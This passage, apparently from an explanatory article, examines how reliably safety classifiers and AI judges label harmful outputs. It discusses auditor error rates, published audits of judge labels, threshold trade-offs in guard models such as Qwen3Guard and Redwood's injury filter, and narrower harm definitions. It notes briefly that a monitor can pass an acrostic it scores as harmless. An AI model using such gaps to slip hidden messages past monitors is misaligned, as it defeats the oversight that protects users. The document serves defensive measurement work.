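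Here *w* is how often the auditor calls a correct label wrong, and *c* is how often the auditor accepts a wrong label. The study measured both by including images with known answers. Its annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. With such an auditor, a clean audit requires about 42,000 items instead of 30,000.

An auditor who wrongly rejects one correct label in 1,000 would report about 30 errors in 30,000 items even if every label were correct. A team can catch these false rejections by re-examining the reported errors, but it can't re-examine the errors that the auditor accepted, because nobody knows which ones they are. If the auditor accepts the same kinds of mistake as the first tier, finding no errors in 30,000 items is weak evidence that few remain. Adding known harmful items to the audit measures how often the auditor misses these mistakes only if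 the added items resemble those that the first tier misses.

### What published audits have found

The three audits below each checked at most a few hundred items, far fewer than 30,000. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports one of the more informative audits. It used a model to label 6,830 responses to harmful requests. Two people then checked 185 of the responses, chosen at random within each combination of model and test condition, without seeing the labels. The published agreement figures imply that about 15 of the 185 were unsafe. The labelling model called about 165 of the 185 safe and was wrong about one of those. It also labelled six safe responses unsafe.

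One miss in 165 is an error rate of 0.6%, which would mean about 37 unsafe responses labelled safe in the full set. But the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, or about 175 responses. This is good evidence that most of the "safe" labels were right, but it can't support claims about failure rates of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The two people agreed on all but one of the 183 responses to which both gave a definite safety label, though any mistake they shared would remain in the reference labels.

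A second audit checked only labels on which two rounds of model review had agreed. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) looked for inconsistencies in the materials of a cybersecurity benchmark, so its labels concern faulty test items, not harmful content. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107. Reviewers who couldn't see the labels then checked 90 of the 1,400 and changed two, both of which had wrongly marked a task as having a problem. The audit sampled some categories more heavily than others, and after correcting for this, the paper estimates an error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400.

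Both errors were among the 25 tasks sampled from a single category of 149. The reviewers found no errors in the other 65 tasks they checked. If those 65 had been a simple random sample of the remaining 1,251 tasks, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be nearly 60 wrong labels among the 1,251.

*Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether chatbots notice time-sensitive dangers. Its labels were least reliable on control conversations, which contained no danger. The auditor judged that 11 chatbot replies labeled as giving no warning had in fact warned of a danger. The auditor labeled each item, then saw the recorded label and clicked to show whether they agreed with it. On 75 of 360 items, the click contradicted the label they had just given, which is a reason to keep the recorded labels hidden from auditors.

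Yang and colleagues did not publish how many unanimous labels their experts changed, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, nobody checked the responses that the initial judge had called safe, so neither project shows how many of those labels were wrong.

### Cautious thresholds

A developer that can't find the remaining misses can still reduce their number by treating more doubtful items as harmful. Redwood's final classifier rejected any sentence it scored above 0.18% for injury. This discarded many harmless sentences, but people who compared filtered stories with unfiltered ones still preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The loss was small because the system could write another sentence to replace a rejected one. A moderation system can't so easily make up for removing a user's harmless post.

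The trade-off between catching unsafe answers and raising false alarms is worse when the classifier is weaker. Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models Yang and colleagues tested, can label an answer "disputed". Counting disputed answers as unsafe instead of safe raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 45% to 60%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 7% to 15%. In the benchmark, where a fifth of the answers were unsafe, this meant about two extra false alarms for each extra catch. If only 1% of answers were unsafe and the same rates held, there would be about 54 extra false alarms for each extra catch.

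Even then, the guard missed 40% of the unsafe answers. A lower threshold catches items that the first tier scores as uncertain, but not an acrostic that it scores as harmless with high confidence. A blanket rule can cover part of that gap. For example, on a system where people rarely need hidden messages, a developer could block all requests for them, including harmless ones.

### Narrower definitions of harm

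Narrowing the definition of harm can make both the first tier and the experts more reliable. Redwood chose physical injury for this reason, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* tried the same approach with an existing benchmark. Keeping only the 41 types of harmful request that automated judges handled best raised their average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. Some of that gain would probably disappear on new data, because the researchers used the same results to choose the types and to measure the gain. Even 70% accuracy is far too low to measure rare failures.

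A narrow rule still has borderline cases, and three of Redwood's four missed snippets were among them. A low failure rate also covers only the harm that the rule defines. Redwood's rule required at least a bruise or a cut, so its filter could pass a sentence in which a character is terrified but unhurt, and the test would correctly record no failure. A developer that also wanted to prevent psychological harm would need another rule, with its own labels and audit.
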